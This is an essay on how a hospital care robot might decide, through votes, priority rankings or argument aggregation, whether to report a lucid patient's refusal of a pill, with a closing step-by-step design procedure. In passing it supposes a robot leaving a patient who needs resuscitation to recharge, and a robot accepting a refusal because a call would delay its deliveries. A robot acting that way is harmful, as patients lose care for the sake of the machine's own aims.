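The argument doesn't apply if a standing instruction already requires the robot to notify the clinician. A vote could then only lead the robot to follow the instruction or break it, and even good voters will sometimes choose wrongly. Suppose three nurses each apply the instruction correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Their majority is right 97.2% of the time, so a robot that follows the vote would disobey a clear instruction in about one case in 36, while a program that looks up the instruction would obey it every time.

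An instruction can also lead to a bad result even when it applies. For such cases Greene and colleagues draw on Aristotle, who thought a good judge needs "equity", the virtue of correcting or supplementing a law where its strict application goes wrong. A vote at the bedside is a poor substitute for equity, because a vote count doesn't show whether the voters have found a flaw in the instruction or simply dislike it. The hospital can let voters flag the instruction for the clinician to revise, without letting them overturn it at the bedside.

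### When several actions are open

If the reasons leave both A and N open, the designer should find out why before adding a vote. The robot may not know whether the pill is a blood thinner or a vitamin, which it can look up. The hospital may never have ranked privacy against safety, and someone with authority may be able to do so. The decision may also belong to one person. A lucid patient decides what she swallows, so no majority can authorise the robot to force the pill on her. Whether to tell her clinician that she refused it is more open to dispute, though some hospitals would leave that to her as well.

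Even a real conflict can be resolved without a vote. Jahn and colleagues let the part of the system that pursues its ordinary goal choose among the permitted actions. This is harmless when the choice is between two corridors, but when it is between A and N, the robot might accept the refusal because a phone call would delay its next delivery. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* describes an agent that picks at random, which treats identical patients differently. A nurse can also decide, but only if one is awake.

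The argument shows that the robot needs some way to choose, but not that it needs a vote. When the people with a claim to be heard disagree, a vote is better than tossing a coin or doing what is convenient for the robot, because the result then depends on what those people think.

### What a rule's properties can justify

Fioravanti and colleagues suggest that a designer can cite the properties of a voting rule "as reasons why a specific decision has been made". This is too strong, as neutrality, one of these properties, shows.

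If a neutral rule picks N from a set of ballots, it will pick A when A and N are swapped on every ballot, even though the patient, the pill and the risk of a stroke stay the same. The rule has the same properties in both cases, so those properties cannot show that the robot ought to report this patient. Only the voters' reasons for their ballots could show that.

Properties such as anonymity and neutrality help the hospital answer complaints about the voting procedure. It can cite anonymity if the patient's daughter suspects that her ballot counted for less than a nurse's, and neutrality if the patient suspects that the software is biased towards reporting people. Where several people have a fair claim to share in a decision, a fair count also gives them a reason to accept the result, as it does for the losing side in an election. But these properties don't address the objection of a patient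 who thinks the robot should have kept her secret, because she is objecting to the decision itself.

The jury theorem offers a stronger link between a fair count and a right answer, but it requires voters who are right more often than wrong, which no voting rule can ensure.

A designer must also cite only properties that her rule has. Fioravanti and colleagues prove that Kemeny and six other rules can choose one option even when a majority prefers another. In the eleven-voter cycle used earlier to compare voting rules, Kemeny picked A although six voters preferred a reminder (R). A hospital could not truthfully tell a relative who wanted the reminder that most voters preferred A to it. Fioravanti and colleagues leave it to future work to find rules that stop people from gaining by lying or by voting several times under different names.

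### Objections to counting

Critics can object that some reasons matter more than others, while a vote counts them all equally. If each reason had one vote, three minor reasons to skip a pill (it tastes bitter, the patient is tired and a favourite television programme is on) would outvote the risk of a stroke. This is a good argument against giving each reason a vote. It is a weaker argument against letting people vote, because a nurse can weigh all four reasons before she fills in her ballot. But her ballot still doesn't show how strongly she feels, so three people who barely prefer option A can outvote two who think it would be a disaster.

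Greene and colleagues ask whether a system could treat its ethical principles as the preferences of one more "dummy" agent. The other voters could then outvote those principles. A ban on deceiving patients, for example, would hold only when enough voters already agreed with it, which defeats the purpose of a ban.

Counting also goes wrong when several votes rest on the same reason. Suppose a night nurse glances at the patient and writes on her chart that she looks confused. Three robots read the chart and report that she lacks capacity. A fourth talks to her for ten minutes and reports that she has it. The count is three to one, but all three votes in the majority rest on the nurse's glance.

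*Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) proposes an alternative to counting votes in such cases. An "adjudicator" program receives conflicting reports over time from agents that may be passing on what others told them. It examines the arguments behind the reports and gives humans a recommendation with its justification. The program must be able to check each step of an argument, not just its conclusion.

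One forerunner that Bringsjord and colleagues discuss is OSCAR, a program by the philosopher John Pollock. OSCAR gives each statement a strength between 0 and 1, and an argument can defeat a statement only if it relies entirely on stronger ones. If the note on the chart has a strength of 0.4 and the conversation 0.7, the conversation prevails however many robots repeat the note. (Bringsjord and colleagues think OSCAR ignores too much of an argument's inner structure.)

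Adjudication is better than voting for disputes about facts. But somebody has to decide how strong each argument is, and two equally strong arguments still leave a tie. Establishing whether the patient has capacity also doesn't determine how much her privacy matters. A designer who holds a vote can still use part of adjudication by asking what each ballot is based on and counting repeated reports of the same observation only once. She should not merge two nurses' ballots just because both read the same chart, since they may weigh it differently.

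A defeater causes a different problem, because it can cancel a reason after people have voted because of it. Suppose nine people vote between A and N, and N wins by five to four. Three of N's supporters gave the harm of a missed dose as their only reason. The robot then learns that the clinician cancelled the prescription last night. The tally still favours N, but without those three ballots A would lead by four to two.

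The robot should look for defeaters before the vote. If one turns up later, it should ask the affected voters again rather than just delete their ballots, because they may have a view about the new situation. Models of voters are less flexible than people, because they will keep predicting the old vote unless the designer included cancelled prescriptions among the features. Whoever decides that a reason no longer applies can swing the result, so someone else should be able to check that decision.

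The last objection is that a vote weakens formal guarantees. Baum and colleagues imagine a robot that leaves a patient who needs resuscitation and goes to recharge, because it expects to save more lives later. They argue that people would not trust such a robot even if its calculations were right, and that the public wants to know beforehand which actions a machine will never take. A vote can't provide that assurance either, since any action on the ballot might win.

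The designer can recover much of the guarantee by controlling what goes on the ballot. If the ballot never includes hiding the pill in the patient's food, no set of votes can make the robot do it. But she cannot prove in advance which of the remaining actions the robot will take, and if voters can change the ranking of reasons, she loses any guarantee about it.

Dropping the vote would still leave some of these difficulties. Seth Baum points out that ethical designs that do not aggregate people's views must also settle questions such as whether future generations count.

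### Voting on actions after hard limits

The most direct arrangement is to remove forbidden actions and let people vote on the rest. Suppose the hospital forbids deceiving lucid patients about their treatment. The robot must delete "hide the pill in her food" before the vote, leaving A, N and R on the ballot. If the forbidden action stayed on the ballot and won a plurality vote, the robot could not carry it out, and the ballots cast for it would not show which of A, N and R those voters preferred.

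Limits can also involve probabilities. Greene and colleagues suggest "chance constraints", which cap the risk of breaking an ethical rule instead of requiring certainty. With the earlier stroke risks of 10% for A, 6% for R and 2% for N, a cap of 5% leaves only N and makes the vote unnecessary. A cap of 8% leaves N and R, and a cap of 12% leaves all three, so whoever sets the cap may have more influence than all the voters together.

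Sometimes two principles of equal rank permit different actions. If privacy permits actions A and R, and safety permits N and R, then R satisfies both and nobody needs to vote. If safety instead permits only N, no action satisfies both principles. For such cases, Baum and colleagues mention a more permissive definition that keeps every action permitted by at least one top-ranked principle. A vote can then choose among A, N and R, although the winner will violate one of the principles.

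The robot can explain which limits applied and how the votes were divided, but it can explain why N was better than A only if the voters also gave their reasons.

### Voting on how to rank the reasons

People can instead vote in advance on which reasons take priority, and the robot can work out what to do when someone refuses a pill. The design by Jahn and colleagues already allows for this, because its outside "Moral Advisor" may be a committee of experts. The advisor corrects the system by naming the type of action it should have taken and a reason for it. If the committee members disagree, they can vote and send one correction, which avoids the deadlock that arises when two nurses teach a robot opposite rankings.

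But a committee's majority votes can produce a cycle, such as privacy above health, health above comfort and comfort above privacy. If the three reasons support A, N and R, every rule ranks below another and none is binding. The committee should use a procedure such as Ranked Pairs, which always produces a ranking without cycles, and agree on a tie-break for cycles in which the majorities are equally large.

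Voting on numerical weights can also produce odd results. Suppose three people each assign weights to the patient's refusal, the stroke risk and her remark that she feels better after lunch, and the robot uses the median weight for each.

| | Refusal (for A) | Stroke risk (for N) | Remark about lunch (for R) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 7 | 1 | 6 | A |
| Omar | 1 | 10 | 9 | N |
| Lena | 9 | 1 | 8 | A |
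| Median | 7 | 1 | 8 | R |

The robot reminds the patient, which is nobody's first choice but is quite a good compromise, since each person scores it only one point below their favourite. The decision is awkward to explain, however, because the robot would have to report that a remark about lunch outweighed both the refusal and the stroke risk, which none of the three people believes.

General rankings can also give bad results in cases the voters did not consider. A committee thinking of blood thinners might rank health above privacy, and the robot would then report a patient who skipped a vitamin. Voting on narrower statements, such as "a likely serious harm comes before privacy", and testing the ranking on old cases before the robot uses it both help.

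### Voting on which arguments to accept

People may also agree on a list of arguments but disagree about which ones to accept. In *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (Awad, Booth and colleagues, 2014), each person labels every argument accepted, rejected or undecided. She must accept an argument if and only if she rejects everything that attacks it, and reject an argument if and only if she accepts something that attacks it. The simplest way to combine people's labels is to give each argument the label it received most often.

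With this method, the group never accepts both an argument and one that attacks it, unless there is a tie. Everyone who accepts the argument for A must reject an argument that attacks it, and everyone who accepts the attacking argument must reject the argument for A. So if more people accept the argument for A than reject it, more people must reject the attacking argument than accept it.

However, the group can reject an argument without accepting any objection to it. Suppose one objection to accepting the refusal is that the patient does not understand the risk, and another is that her son pressed her to refuse. The reply that she explained the risk correctly this morning contradicts the first objection, and the reply that her son has not been in touch contradicts the second.

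| | Ines | Omar | Lena | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She does not understand the risk | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Her son pressed her | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| The robot should accept her refusal | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |

The majority votes against accepting the refusal, but it also rejects both objections and accepts both replies. This is the discursive dilemma again, with arguments in place of conditions. If the patient asks what was wrong with her refusal, the robot cannot give an answer that a majority supports.

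Awad and colleagues prove that this problem also affects methods other than plurality. For any group with an even number of members, no method that treats people alike and arguments alike can both respect unanimity and always produce labels that fit together. Suppose the arguments for A and N attack each other, and both attack the argument for R. Two relatives accept only the argument for A, two accept only the argument for N, and all four reject the argument for R. The method has to give the arguments for A and N the same label. It cannot accept both, because they attack each other. If it accepts neither, nothing justifies rejecting the argument for R, which everyone rejected.

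Avoiding ties does not remove the impossibility. If each argument may only receive a label that somebody gave it, the five arguments about the patient's understanding and her son lead to a similar impossibility for any group whose size is a multiple of three. Plurality works for an argument when its label and those of all its attackers always determine one another. The arguments for A and N meet this condition if there are no other arguments, but then people might as well vote on the actions.

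### Voting on which arguments attack which

*Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Chen and Endriss, 2017) considers people who disagree about which arguments attack which. Suppose Ines and Omar both think the risk of a stroke counts against accepting the refusal. Ines thinks a clear scan answers this objection, while Omar thinks another drug the patient takes answers it. Lena thinks a lucid patient may run the risk, so she sees no objection to answer. All three conclude that the robot may accept the refusal.

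If the three voters vote on each attack separately, the objection passes two to one, and each answer fails because it gets only one vote. The combined view then contains an unanswered objection to the action that all three support.

The nomination rule is more generous and counts an attack if at least one person recognises it. Both answers then count, and accepting the refusal remains defensible. Chen and Endriss prove that, with four or more arguments, this is the only rule meeting six standard conditions that always keeps a set of arguments defensible when everyone considers it so. The conditions include treating people alike and treating attacks alike. But the rule also lets one person block an action by raising an objection that nobody has thought to answer.

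Even the nomination rule cannot always preserve agreement about a single argument, because people may defend that argument with different sets of supporting arguments. Only a dictatorship can guarantee that such agreement survives when there are at least four arguments and the rule decides every attack separately and by the same standard, keeps any attack that everyone recognises and adds none that nobody does. The combined attacks can also form a cycle when no individual's do. If there are at least as many arguments as people, a rule that decides attacks separately and by the same standard must give somebody a veto to guarantee that this never happens.

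*Collective Argumentation* (2021) reaches further impossibility results for people who agree about the attacks but disagree about which arguments support which.

As elsewhere in voting theory, the solution is to stop deciding each item separately. Distance-based rules can choose a coherent view close to what people submitted, but Chen and Endriss note that these rules are computationally intractable in general. *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016) describes three methods that restore consistency in later stages.

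None of these theorems shows how often these problems would occur on a ward. Three nurses with six arguments can check the result themselves. A vote on arguments is therefore more useful for finding the source of a disagreement than for deciding what the robot does. For example, if the nurses reject A but no objection to it survives, they know what to discuss.

| What people vote on | When | What the robot can explain | Main risk |
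|---|---|---|---|
| Actions that pass the hard limits | During the case | The limits and the count | The count contains no reason for the action |
| Priority or weight of reasons | Before the case | Which reason prevailed | The ranking misfires in an unforeseen case |
| Arguments or attacks | During the case | Which objections the group accepted | The accepted views may not fit together |

### A procedure for the designer

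For a care robot, a vote on actions is the best default, with a vote on priorities for disputes that keep coming back. The designer could proceed in this order:

1. Look for an instruction that settles the case. If the instruction and the known facts require one action, the robot takes it without a vote.
2. Remove forbidden actions and cancelled reasons. If one action remains, or one satisfies all the top-ranked principles, the robot takes it. If nothing remains, it calls a human.
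3. Find out why several actions remain. The robot looks up missing facts, sends conflicting reports to an adjudicator or a nurse, and leaves a decision to the patient if it is hers to make.
4. If the same conflict between reasons keeps returning, ask a committee to vote on their priority. Until it has done so, treat each case separately.
5. Otherwise, hold a vote on the remaining actions. Merge duplicate options, fix the voting rule and the tie-break beforehand, and collect each ballot with its grounds before the voters see one another's answers. Ranked Pairs is a reasonable rule if software writes the list of actions.
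6. Call a human if the winner has less than two thirds of the votes against any rival, if its supporters' grounds cannot all be true, or if the action is hard to undo.

The robot should keep a record at each step, covering the facts and their sources, the actions it removed and why, the original ballots and the grounds for them, the voting rule, the margins, and the name of anyone who overrode the result. With the stored arguments that Baum and colleagues propose, a person should be able to work through a decision independently and reach the same result. They can check the vote by recounting the ballots, and can partly check the ethical reasoning using the recorded grounds. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards can't replace this record because, as Baum and colleagues warn, reasons reconstructed in hindsight may not be the ones that produced the decision.

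Suppose the lucid patient refuses her pill at eight in the morning. No instruction covers her case, the prescription is still valid, and the hospital has not let her decide whether anyone is notified. The robot rules out hiding the pill and consults the nine voters from the earlier comparison of voting rules. N wins, but its majority over A again falls short of two thirds, and a report would be hard to take back in any case. The robot calls the nurse on duty and plans a reminder for after lunch.

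The hospital also has to decide in advance what the robot does if the nurse has not answered by the time the pill stops being useful.
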